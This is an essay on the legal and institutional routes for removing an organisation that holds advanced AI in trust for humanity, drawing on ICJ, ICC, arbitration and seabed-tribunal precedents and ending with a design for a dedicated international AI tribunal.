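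By contrast, a political body removed the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, according to Just Security's *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor*. On July 24, 2026, the Assembly of States Parties voted 82 to 13, with 15 abstentions, to remove him over sexual misconduct allegations that he denies.

These European and international cases are better evidence that courts can review a removal than that they will order one. Rimšēvičs and Bustani both challenged decisions against them and won, whereas people in State B want a court to order a removal. Each case also concerned one official's conduct, which is easier to judge than years of an organization's decisions about who can use its technology.

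### Which grounds suit a court

Some complaints against an AI trustee closely resemble those in Cresson's case, while others are more like the dispute over North Carolina's map. The table lists the complaints from most to least suitable for a court to decide.

| Ground for removal | What the judge must decide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Missed audits | Did the trustee deliver the audits its charter requires? | How many missed audits make a serious breach |
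| Self-dealing | Did the trustee or its insiders take a benefit that the charter forbids? | Tracing the money |
| Refusing inspection | Did the trustee have a good reason to keep inspectors out? | Claims of military or commercial secrecy |
| Unsafe deployment | Did the trustee release a system without reasonable care? | Experts disagree about the risks |
| Unfair sharing of benefits | Did some people get too much and others too little? | Nobody agrees on what a fair share is |

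Missed audits are the easiest ground for removal to judge because the court mainly has to check whether the audits were done on time. Likewise, the breach that the ICJ considered beyond dispute in 1971 was South Africa's refusal to send reports. The judge would still have to decide whether the breach was serious. A report that arrives a week late is a poor reason to transfer the world's most capable AI to another trustee, but three years without a report would be hard to excuse.

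In the running example, people in State B probably care most about prices and the one-year delay, which both fall under unfair sharing. But their stronger legal claim is that the trustee passed the proceeds to its owners. The trustee says this income pays for research that benefits everyone, and a judge could check that against its accounts. If it earned $20 billion abroad, spent $2 billion on research and paid the rest to shareholders, the judge could reject the defense without deciding what a hospital in State B should pay. The claim would be weaker if the charter allowed the shareholders a reasonable profit.

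Unsafe deployment is harder for a court to judge, but judges have ways to decide technical disputes without settling the science. In 2014 the ICJ considered whether Japan's whaling in the Antarctic was "for purposes of scientific research", as the whaling convention required. The Court asked whether the program's design was reasonable for Japan's stated aims, without judging whether the science was good. Japan had planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. It killed no humpbacks and very few fin whales, yet it kept the same research goals. The Court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4.

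A judge could compare an AI trustee's conduct with its own safety policy in the same way. Suppose the policy requires 30 days of tests for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the trustee releases the model after four days. The judge could find a breach without knowing how dangerous the model is. But if judges relied only on the trustee's policy, the trustee could protect itself by promising very little, so judges would also need some minimum standard of care that competent developers accept.

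When a trustee is accused of sharing AI unfairly, it may be best to separate finding the facts from deciding whether to remove it. *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform* (Opinio Juris, 2026) suggests a similar division for the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. Judges would first establish what happened, and governments would vote on removal only if the judges had found serious misconduct. For AI, a court could find that foreign hospitals pay three times as much and that safety does not explain the difference. A political body could then decide whether that is unfair enough to end the trustee's authority.

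A serious objection to relying on the grounds that suit courts best is that a trustee could avoid all of them while serving only a small part of humanity. It could file every audit on time, pay its owners nothing improper and let inspectors in. Courts would leave it in place, and it might even cite its clean record as proof that it was doing its job. More precise duties in the charter would reduce this problem, but nobody can foresee every way a trustee might neglect the people it is meant to serve.

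### Secret evidence and court-appointed experts

Much of the evidence about an AI trustee would be secret. Test results can reveal how to misuse a model, and a copy of the model would be very valuable to a rival. The simplest solution is to let only the judge see such evidence, but that is often unfair to the side that hasn't seen it.

Hungary uses this arrangement in immigration cases that involve national security, according to *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026). The immigration authority must follow the security agencies' opinion, and neither it nor the foreigner learns the reasons. Judges can read the classified file, but Matevžič, a lawyer at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, argues that their access does not help people challenge accusations they have never seen. The EU's Court of Justice held in *ZZ* (2013) that governments may limit the right to an effective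 remedy only as far as strictly necessary.

Secrecy could hurt either side in an AI case. If State A's intelligence service told the judge privately that the trustee had leaked a model, the trustee could not answer the charge. If the trustee showed its test records only to the judge, the claimants could not point out flaws in them. For example, the records might show that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, but the tested model might be an older version than the one released. The claimants' expert might notice this, while a judge reading alone could easily miss it.

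Courts have several ways to handle secret evidence. They can show it to outside lawyers and experts who promise not to pass it on. In some British security cases, a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the file and argues for the person who is not allowed to see it, but normally cannot discuss the secret material with that person. These arrangements help somewhat, but they would work poorly if only the claimants' own engineers could explain what a document meant.

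Judges can also appoint their own experts. In *Letterstedt*, the Cape court sent the accounts to a lawyer who worked with an accountant. The lawyer disallowed some of the Board's charges, but the Privy Council noted that in his first report he did not seem to have understood one entry, for about £4,396. An AI system would be much harder to examine than those accounts.

The US government's case against Microsoft is a closer model. A 2002 judgment created a committee of three software experts to help check that Microsoft was obeying it, and gave them confidential access to the company's source code. A court deciding whether a trustee is fit to hold advanced AI could use a similar committee before judgment. The court might struggle to find members, since many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the trustee, its competitors or a government with an interest in the result.

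### The burden of proof

The claimant in a civil case normally has to show that its version of events is more likely than not to be true. People in State B would therefore be wise to accuse the trustee only of what they need to prove to have it removed. Letterstedt's daughter got the Board removed without proving fraud, but she had to pay her own costs because she persisted with that accusation on appeal.

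Under trust law, a court may resolve doubts against a trustee that has not kept proper accounts, and a trustee that has dealt with itself usually has to justify the transaction. These rules would help claimants a good deal with missed audits and self-dealing, but less with safety, where the records may be complete yet hard to interpret.

International courts may also draw conclusions from indirect evidence when one side controls the rest. The Corfu Channel case (1949) arose after 44 British sailors died when their ships struck mines in Albanian waters, where Britain could not freely investigate. Because Albania kept a close watch on the channel, the ICJ inferred that Albania must have known about the mines. But when Britain refused to hand over some naval orders, citing secrecy, the Court did not hold the refusal against it. A trustee of advanced AI that withheld its test records for security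 reasons might hope for the same treatment.

It is less clear how sure a judge should be before removing the trustee. The ordinary civil standard, just over 50%, makes sense if removing a good trustee is about as harmful as keeping a bad one. If the first mistake does harm *R* and the second does harm *K*, a judge who wants to minimize expected harm should remove the trustee only when the probability that it is unfit is above *R* / (*R* + *K*). If moving the models from a good trustee to an untested successor would be three times as harmful as keeping a bad trustee, the threshold is 75%. If keeping a trustee careless enough to cause a catastrophe would be four times as harmful as replacing a good one, the threshold is 20%.

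A judge has no legal basis for choosing between those figures, because the choice depends on how to weigh the risks to different people. Whoever writes the trustee's charter would have to set the standard of proof in advance, and might reasonably set a lower one for a short suspension than for permanent removal. But the Latvian case suggests that a court will want to see some evidence even for a suspension.

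## Whether a removal order would be obeyed

If a court finds the trustee unfit and orders it to give up the AI, someone has to carry out the order. In Ann's case, the land registry and the bank would do it. The ICJ cannot count on such help, and no public registry lists who controls an AI model.

A court can issue a declaration that the trustee's authority ended on June 1, for example, or an order to hand over the models and passwords by July 1. Cautious judges may prefer a declaration, which takes effect in law even if the trustee does nothing. But the trustee would still have the models. Namibia became independent only 19 years after the ICJ declared South Africa's presence there illegal. The people in State B need both a declaration and an order, because a successor must have the models as well as the legal authority to run them.

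### Article 94 and the veto

Article 94 of the Charter of the United Nations requires each member to comply with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state fails to do so, the winner may go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or decide on measures to enforce the judgment. Karin Oellers-Frahm, a specialist in international courts, notes that the Charter's authors knew states do not always act as they should. But the Council is free to do nothing, and any permanent member can veto a proposal, even if it is the state that lost the case. (A state must abstain from some votes on its own disputes, but that rule does not cover Article 94.)

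Nicaragua won a judgment against the United States at the International Court of Justice but could not get it enforced. On June 27, 1986, the Court ordered the United States, which had stopped taking part in the case, to end its unlawful support for the contra rebels and to pay compensation, in an amount to be set later (*Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, 1986). Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. In October, 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for a resolution calling for full and immediate compliance, and the United States vetoed it (Security Council Report, *S/18428*). The General Assembly then passed a similar resolution by 94 votes to 3, but it had no power to enforce it.

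Nicaragua then asked the Court to set the compensation. In 1990 its voters elected a new government, which wanted American aid. It dropped the claim in September 1991, and the United States never paid.

The Council has never used Article 94 to enforce a judgment, and Security Council Report's *The Rule of Law* (2016) found that the Council has rarely used its relationship with the Court. If State A is the United States or China, Article 94 will not help State B. It might help if State A has no veto and no permanent member is willing to protect it.

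Nicaragua's case is an extreme one, however. Other governments have given up money and even territory after losing at the ICJ.

| Case | Filed | Main judgment | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya/Chad | August 1990 | February 1994 | Libya withdrew its troops from the disputed Aouzou Strip by the end of May |
| Cameroon v. Nigeria | March 1994 | October 2002 | Nigeria withdrew its troops from the Bakassi peninsula in 2006 and handed it over in 2008 |
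| Congo v. Uganda | June 1999 | December 2005 | Uganda began paying in 2022, after a second judgment set the amount |

Libya's withdrawal is probably the best evidence that a government will hand over something valuable because the ICJ tells it to. But Libya had agreed with Chad to bring that case, and Nigeria left Bakassi only after the UN brokered a further agreement. State A would be less likely to cooperate if it had fought the case from the start.

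### When national courts do not apply the judgment

Even a government that wants to obey the ICJ may be unable to do so under its own law. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact Mexico's consulate, although a treaty required them to. Mexico sued, and in 2004 the ICJ held that the United States had to review the cases of about 50 Mexicans, including his. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

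In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. The majority agreed that the United States had an international duty to obey the ICJ. But it read "undertakes to comply" in Article 94 as a promise that the political branches would act later, so the ICJ's judgment did not bind American courts unless Congress passed a law. The president could not make it binding by himself. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

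Legislation may not be enough to ensure that a ruling is obeyed either. After the ICJ held in 2012 that Italy had violated Germany's immunity, Italy's parliament passed a law to carry out the judgment. Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the key parts in 2014 because they denied victims of Nazi crimes access to a court.

In the running example, State A's president might accept the ICJ's judgment and order the AI agency to hand over its models. The agency's board could then ask a national court to block the order, arguing that only parliament can take away powers that parliament gave it. State A could prevent this by passing a law in advance that makes the judgment binding on its courts and on the agency. Some treaties go further. For example, decisions of the Seabed Disputes Chamber are directly enforceable in member states' courts.

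### Arbitral awards

In arbitration, the parties agree to let private judges decide their dispute. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 states must enforce arbitral awards made in other countries. They may refuse only on a few grounds, for example that one side had no chance to present its case or that enforcement would violate their own country's public policy.

Suppose the AI company's charter lets any foreign customer take it to arbitration, and a hospital in State B wins $50 million. The hospital could collect from the company's bank accounts in Germany or Japan without State A's help.

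An award that removed the company as trustee would be harder to enforce. A German court could seize money in Germany, but it could not install new management at a data center in State A. State A's courts could, but they may refuse to enforce an award if their law does not let arbitrators decide that kind of dispute. Many states also apply the convention only to commercial disputes.

The company would probably rely on the public-policy exception too. American judges have read it narrowly. An American company had abandoned work on a paperboard mill in Egypt around the time of the 1967 war, when Egypt broke off relations with the United States. When arbitrators ordered it to pay damages, it argued that enforcing the award would go against American foreign policy. In 1974 a federal appeals court in New York enforced the award anyway, reasoning that public policy means a country's most basic ideas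 of justice and not its diplomatic position. That precedent helps people in State B, but the award was for only about $300,000, and a judge might see public policy differently if an award gave away the country's most capable AI.

States can resist even awards of money. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won a $50 billion award against Russia in 2014 and were still trying to collect more than a decade later. Property that a state uses for public purposes is generally immune from seizure, and State A's agency would say that its data centers serve public purposes.

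### Pressure on the judges

A government can also target the judges. The International Criminal Court (ICC) could not remove an AI trustee, but its recent experience suggests what judges might face if they tried.

The dispute is partly about consent. The United States has not joined the ICC and denies that the court may try citizens of non-member states. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes on a member's territory, whoever commits them. In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller connects the American objection to the consent rule that also limits the ICJ. He answers that because states may try foreigners for crimes on their own territory, they may pool that power in a court. People in State B could make a similar argument about harm the trustee does there, and State A would presumably object just as strongly.

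President Trump authorized sanctions on ICC officials in February 2025. That December the State Department added two judges to the list. Its statement, *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* (Rubio, 2025), gives as one reason their votes three days earlier with the majority against an Israeli appeal. The sanctions block any assets the judges have in the United States and bar them and their families from the country, according to *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (JURIST, 2025). *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer* (ABC News) reported that by August 2026 the list included nine of the court's 18 judges. One was its president, Tomoko Akane, whom only Russia had sanctioned before, according to *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (Shelton, 2026).

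These measures affect even judges who never travel to the United States. Businesses that help a sanctioned person risk large fines, and individuals who do so risk prison, so many stop dealing with the judges. Newsday reported that Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, bought an e-book shortly after the United States sanctioned her, and that it later disappeared from her device. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *The US lawfare against the international justice system* (2026) attributes the sanctions' worldwide effect to the reach of American banks and technology companies. Prost and two other judges sued the Trump administration in Manhattan in June 2026, arguing that the sanctions were meant to punish and coerce them (Psaledakis, *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*, 2026).

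On October 9, 2026, the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that for 180 days the Treasury would allow transactions needed to keep the court running, to give member states time to show progress on American concerns. That period ends on April 7, 2027.

The ICC has said that the sanctions will not stop its work. On December 7 its 125 members unanimously agreed to set up a group of up to 11 states for talks, but they did not adopt American demands to limit the court's powers (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). A week earlier, though, several diplomats had said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified" (van den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of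 US sanctions*). So a powerful state may have more success pressuring the governments that support a court than pressuring its judges.

A court that tried to remove an AI trustee could be even more exposed, because its staff might use the trustee's own models to translate documents and search the evidence.

### Handing over an AI system

An AI trustee could hand over its models and still keep copies, unlike the trustee of a house, because a model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The court would therefore have to forbid the old trustee to use any copies, and someone would have to check that it obeyed.

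Regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models before. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. But a regulator can hardly prove that no copies remain. If the old trustee sold a forbidden model to the public, people would probably notice, whereas State A's intelligence service could use one in secret for years. Whoever physically controls the chips and data centers could also keep the system running after the judgment.

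The successor must also be able to run the AI. The bank that replaces Ann already manages thousands of similar accounts, but very few organizations could take over the world's most capable AI, and most of them are the trustee's competitors. A successor would need engineers who know the system, and courts generally do not force people to work for an employer against their will. If most of the engineers refused to move, the successor might have the weights but be unable to fix a serious security flaw in them.

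Large handovers are slow even when everyone cooperates. AT&T agreed to the breakup of its telephone monopoly, and a judge approved it in August 1982, but the company needed until January 1984 to carry it out.

It would probably be easier to leave the organization intact and replace the people who run it. American judges sometimes do this by appointing a receiver, a person who manages an organization under the court's supervision. In 2006 a federal judge put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons after finding that poor care was causing needless deaths. That receiver took over part of a state government, so the method could suit an AI agency as well as a company. Receivership would still require a court with real power in State A, and it might not be temporary, since the California receivership has lasted well over a decade.

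### Slow judgments and interim orders

The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ in November 2019, and the court gave its judgment seven years later, in November 2026. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few plausible paragraphs, in the month the case began. GPT-2 is now so outdated that winning control of it in court would be of little use.

Seven years is long even for the ICJ, but contested cases commonly take three or four, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. If State B sues over Model 5 and the trustee is running Model 9 by the time State B wins, an order to hand over Model 5 would be nearly useless. State B should ask for control of whatever systems the trustee operates on the date of the judgment, along with the code and data needed to train the next model.

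The Court can act much faster through interim orders, called provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights while a case is pending. Lawyers long disagreed about whether states had to obey them, because Article 41 of the Court's Statute refers only to measures that "ought to be taken".

The Court settled this in LaGrand (2001). Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, was due to be executed in Arizona on March 3, 1999, and as in Medellín's case, officials had not told him of his right to contact his consulate. Germany sued on March 2. The next day, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the execution until the case was over, but Arizona carried it out that day. Two years later the judges held, by 13 votes to 2, that the United States had breached a binding order. They reasoned that the Court could not do its job if a state were free to destroy the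 subject of the case before judgment.

To get such an order, State B would have to show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are at least plausible, and that waiting would risk irreparable harm. It could ask the Court to stop the agency from destroying records or selling its models, and perhaps to make the agency leave a copy of the weights with a neutral custodian. The Court would be very unlikely to remove the agency at this stage, since that would give State B everything it wanted before the trial.

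States do not always obey binding orders. In July 2008 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States not to execute Medellín while it considered a further request from Mexico, and Texas executed him three weeks later. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets a state go to the Security Council if the other party does not comply with a "judgment", but lawyers disagree about whether that includes interim orders such as this one.

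### What an ignored ruling can still do

A ruling that State A ignores could still change what other states and companies do. *The ICJ Opinions on Palestine* (2026), from the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka, argues that the Court's opinions can strengthen accountability internationally and within countries. If a court found the AI trustee unfit, governments could stop buying from it, chipmakers could refuse to supply it, and engineers might not want to work for it.

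The Chagos opinion gives this argument some support. Britain at first dismissed it as merely advisory. Mauritius spent the next six years using it to win votes and allies, and in May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand over the islands. The plan then met opposition in London and Washington.

The sanctions on the ICC suggest the opposite. Companies around the world stopped serving the court's judges because the US government could punish them if they continued. A hospital in State C would face no such penalty from the ICJ if it kept buying from a removed trustee, but State A could cut it off for switching to the successor.

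Whether customers leave the trustee would then depend largely on how good the alternatives are. The hospital in State C loses little by leaving if another developer's model is only a few months behind, but if the trustee is years ahead, even governments that accept the ruling may keep buying from it.

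## A special international tribunal for AI trustees

Most of the obstacles so far arise because existing courts were not created to remove AI trustees. States could set up a tribunal for this purpose and write rules on which trustees it can judge, who can file a case, and what happens to the models after a trustee is removed. States have already done something similar for the deep seabed.

### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

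The International Seabed Authority is something like a trustee for humanity. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, which has about 170 members, describes the seabed beyond any country's waters as the common heritage of mankind. Rights to its minerals, including lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor, belong to mankind as a whole, and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. It signs contracts with states and companies that want to explore or mine there.

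Disputes about this go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Its 11 judges are members of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court of 21 judges in Hamburg.

Unlike the ICJ, the Chamber can judge a private company. Article 187 of the Convention covers disputes between member states, between a member state and the Authority, and between the parties to a mining contract, which may be companies. The Authority has immunity in national courts, but a member state or a contractor can take it to the Chamber. Some disputes about what a contract means go to commercial arbitration instead, though the arbitrators must refer any question about the Convention's seabed rules to the Chamber.

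A company accepts all this before it gets a contract. Annex III of the Convention, reproduced by the Philippine maritime affairs institute IMOA, requires every applicant "without exception" to agree to obey the Authority's decisions and to treat its own obligations as enforceable. The company also needs a member state to sponsor it, and that state must use its own laws to make sure the company keeps its promises.

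Under Article 189, the Chamber may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own or declare the Authority's rules invalid. Suppose the Authority requires every contractor to leave 30% of the ore in place. A contractor could not ask the judges to lower the figure to 20%, but it could argue that the Authority broke the contract in applying the rule, or misused its power by enforcing the rule only against companies from one country.

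The rules on ending a contractor's rights are the most useful part for AI. Article 18 of Annex III allows the Authority to suspend or end those rights in only two situations:

1. The contractor has ignored warnings and committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of the contract's fundamental terms and the seabed rules.
2. The contractor has disobeyed a final, binding decision in a dispute.

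For anything less, the Authority can impose a fine. Except in an environmental emergency, it must give the contractor a reasonable chance to go to court before any penalty takes effect. A contractor that filed one report late would probably pay a fine. If one kept dumping waste after two warnings, the Authority could decide to end the contract, but it would have to wait while the contractor challenged that decision.

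Article 39 of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* requires member states to enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court. For example, a ruling against a German contractor would have the same force in Germany as one from Germany's top court.

This is a good model for removing a company that works under a trustee. But on the seabed the trustee is the Authority, and the Chamber can't remove it. The beneficiaries can't sue either, so a fisherman in Fiji who thinks the Authority has betrayed mankind would have to persuade a member state to bring the case.

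The Chamber is also largely untested. Through 2024 it had decided no case between opposing parties and had given one advisory opinion, in 2011, on the duties of states that sponsor contractors.

### American mining permits outside the system

The United States never joined the Convention. A 1980 American law allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine the seabed in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up licensing, and within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state had the right to mine there outside the Convention.

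The American process has continued anyway. A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., said in June 2026 that it had cleared an early regulatory step, according to Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*. NOAA then certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office. In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration license and a permit for commercial mining, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). (The exploration leases described by Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, are a separate matter, because they cover US federal waters.)

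Neither the United States nor the American subsidiary has agreed to the Chamber's jurisdiction, so other countries cannot challenge the permits there. The one lawsuit against the certification is in an American court and relies on American law. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) explains that two conservation groups accuse NOAA of withholding documents that the public had a right to see. The court will not decide whether the seabed belongs to mankind, but if the groups win, NOAA may have to publish the documents and start again.

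The Authority still has some influence. In 2025 two other subsidiaries of The Metals Company, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, held exploration contracts with the Authority that they could lose. That July its governing council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. Member states can also refuse to recognize the company's title to the ore, which could put off buyers.

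A company that holds advanced AI could stay outside such a system more easily than a miner could. A miner needs buyers to accept that it owns the ore, but an AI company already has its models and can sell access to them without any international body's approval. A tribunal for AI would therefore need to control something the trustee wants, such as a license to operate, access to chips or access to foreign markets.

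Even if the United States joined the Convention, the Chamber's rulings might not take effect there directly. In the *Medellín* case, Justice John Paul Stevens cited Article 39 as an example of treaty language that does make international judgments part of domestic law, an unusually strong power for an international court. But UNCLOS Debate's *Language in implementing advice and consent resolution limits self executability* notes that the Senate's draft resolution approving the Convention would limit that power.

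### What AI proposals provide for

None of the main proposals for governing advanced AI internationally would let a judge remove a trustee.

The draft "Intelsat for AGI" treaty, written by the philosopher William MacAskill and published by Forethought in January 2026, has no court, no arbitration clause and no procedure for removal. Enforcement is one of several major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52%, so the other members could not enforce the treaty against it even if they all agreed. The United States and the other founders together would hold 67%, just enough to meet the two-thirds threshold.

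The draft relies on physical safeguards instead. Leaders of all nine suggested founding members would have switches that could shut down the project's data centers. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, and decrypting them would require at least six founders to agree. These safeguards could stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would be less useful for replacing a bad trustee, because a shutdown leaves nobody running the AI.

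The original Intelsat built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its 1971 agreement required binding arbitration for legal disputes among member governments, or between them and the organization, if the two sides could not settle them. But the arbitrators could not expel a member, because that decision belonged to the assembly of member governments.

Intelsat also replaced its managing company without a court. Comsat, an American corporation, managed the network from 1964 and at first held more than half the votes. Other members disliked this, and the 1971 agreement provided for an international director general to take over management during the 1970s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model partly because AGI will probably serve mostly commercial purposes. Comsat's replacement is another reason to study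 Intelsat, because a powerful country let an international body take over from its own company. However, that country had agreed to the change, and nobody had accused Comsat of betraying a trust.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, has published a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. An executive council, at first made up of those two countries, would appoint, and could recall, the head of a technical body. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then tell it to give up AI hardware.

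The council decides by consensus, so if China accused the United States of secretly training a forbidden model, the United States could block the finding. The draft's dispute article does not send cases to the ICJ. However, it is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, as the commentary mentions, encourages members to use that court. Scher and colleagues wanted a process fast enough that countries would wait for its result before acting alone, perhaps with cyberattacks or even airstrikes. A court would need to be nearly as fast to persuade countries to wait.

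Other writers mention courts or disputes without discussing removal. The legal scholar Jianyun Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), proposes a world AI organization with "mechanisms for dispute resolution" but does not describe them. In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) want each AI developer to set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff. It would decide how the developer's written rules for its models apply in hard cases, such as whether a model that discovers falsified pollution reports should alert the authorities. The developer would then use the rulings to train its next model.

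Darmon and Reed put their court inside the company partly because outsiders cannot change a model's weights. They also think Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, was weaker because it was outside Meta. Meta could ignore its recommendations, its members worked part-time, and it decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. These are good reasons to put a court that interprets a model's rules inside the company, but a court that might remove the company's leaders should not consist of people those leaders can fire.

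### How a tribunal for AI could work

The design below combines parts of the seabed system with changes for AI. Its founders could be a few states or many.

#### Consent as a condition of power

The treaty would let a body hold the most capable AI only if its charter accepts the tribunal's jurisdiction. Member states would write the same condition into their licensing laws, so that an AI company without the clause could not legally operate there. The charter could include something like this:

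> (a) The Trustee accepts the Tribunal's jurisdiction over any claim that it has breached this Charter, and waives its immunity from such claims and from the Tribunal's orders.
>
> (b) The Trustee may not withdraw this consent while it controls a Covered System. If it tries to, the Tribunal may suspend its authority.
>
> (c) If the Tribunal removes the Trustee, control of every Covered System passes to the Successor named in Schedule 1, along with the code, data, keys and contracts needed to run it.

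Paragraph (b) is there because states have left the ICJ's jurisdiction when cases went against them. States would need a similar rule for themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest a strict one, under which a state must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large AI chip clusters before leaving their coalition. A government would hesitate to sign that, but a weaker rule would let it leave as soon as its trustee was in trouble.

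#### Who may file

Any state could bring a case, even one that had not joined the treaty. The treaty would create a public advocate, an independent official who could investigate complaints from anyone and sue on behalf of the beneficiaries. If the advocate refused to act, people or associations could ask three of the judges for permission to bring the case themselves.

The teacher in Nairobi could then complain without showing that the trustee had harmed her personally, and the three judges would reject hopeless cases early. If a claimant lost, nobody could file the same claim again without important new evidence, such as proof of fraud.

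#### How judges are chosen

Member states elect judges to the law of the sea tribunal by two-thirds of the votes cast. Judges serve nine-year terms and may stand for re-election, but may not have a financial interest in a business that exploits the sea or seabed. An AI tribunal could copy most of these rules and bar its judges from owning shares in AI developers. But it should limit them to a single term, so that they do not need their governments' support to keep their jobs.

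Judges from the countries in a dispute can sit on the sea tribunal's full bench, and a side without a judge of its own nationality may choose one. The Seabed Disputes Chamber can form three-judge panels for disputes between states, and the parties' nationals cannot sit on those. The stricter rule seems better for an AI tribunal, given the evidence that international judges tend to favor their own countries. The treaty would have to exclude nationals of the trustee's home state even when the trustee is a company or an international organization.

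The judges would also need permanent technical staff who do not work for any AI developer. In the running example, they could check whether the model in the trustee's safety records is the one it released.

#### A closed list of grounds

A short list of grounds would keep the judges away from the broad question of what is good for humanity. The seabed rules provide two of the grounds, but they need a third. "Persistent" violations take time, and some failures by an AI trustee could be disastrous the first time. The tribunal could remove a trustee if:

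1. it keeps breaching a specific duty after a written warning, for example by missing safety audits or refusing inspectors;
2. it disobeys a final order of the tribunal;
3. it intentionally does something on a short list of irreversible acts, such as secretly selling a copy of its models.

The second ground could help with unfair sharing, which is otherwise hard for judges to assess. The seabed Authority's assembly of member states decides how to share the benefits of mining. Suppose a similar assembly of the AI treaty's members adopts a rule that no foreign hospital may pay more than 1.5 times the home price without a cost-based reason. A hospital in State B pays $3 million a year, while hospitals in State A pay $1 million. The tribunal finds no cost-based reason for the difference and orders the trustee to charge the hospital no more than $1.5 million. If, a year later, the trustee still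 charges $3 million, the judges can remove it for disobeying the order without deciding what a fair price is.

The weakness of this arrangement is that if the assembly's members could not agree on a rule, the trustee could keep charging foreigners three times as much and stay within its charter.

#### Interim orders

The tribunal would need to act within days when delay could be dangerous. Three duty judges could suspend a release or freeze copies of the models for up to 30 days, and the full tribunal would then hear both sides. A dispute about prices could wait for the ordinary procedure, because the trustee can refund money later.

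The treaty could also set a deadline for a final judgment, perhaps nine months, which would be fast for an international court. Meeting it would require short hearings and strict limits on documents, which could hurt the claimants if the trustee has most of the evidence. The trustee would therefore have to keep standard records from the beginning and give them to the advocate on request.

#### A successor that is ready

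The charter would name a successor in advance, and the treaty's members would review the choice every two years. To make the handover easier, the trustee would keep the models, data centers and employment contracts in a separate operating company. After a removal, the successor would receive that company's shares, and most of the engineers could keep their jobs under new management.

American regulators do something like this when a bank fails. They closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. By Monday morning the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had moved the deposits and nearly all the assets to a new bank under its control. It also offered employees extra pay to stay for 45 days. The agency had legal power over everything it moved, and the bank's home government carried out the takeover. An AI tribunal would need the same cooperation from State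 A.

A named successor would gain a great deal if the trustee were found unfit. The successor should therefore have no right to file a case, and the advocate should treat any evidence it offers with suspicion.

### The running example before the tribunal

In all three versions of the example, State A has joined the treaty and the charter forbids unreasonable payments to the trustee's owners.

Those payments are again the best basis for removal. The public advocate would issue a warning, and the tribunal could remove the trustee if the payments continued. The judges could also hear the complaint about hospital prices if the assembly had adopted a pricing rule. They should probably leave the complaint about early access for home firms to the assembly, unless the trustee had broken a specific promise.

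What happens after judgment depends more on who the trustee is.

| Trustee | How it consents | Who carries out a removal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its charter, which State A's licensing law requires | State A's courts and company registry | State A may say that the transfer endangers its security |
| State agency | The treaty, and a law that makes rulings binding in State A | State A's government | The government that loses the case has to enforce it |
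| International organization | The founding treaty, which waives its immunity before the tribunal | Member states, through the switches and keys they hold | State A's police can still take over the headquarters |

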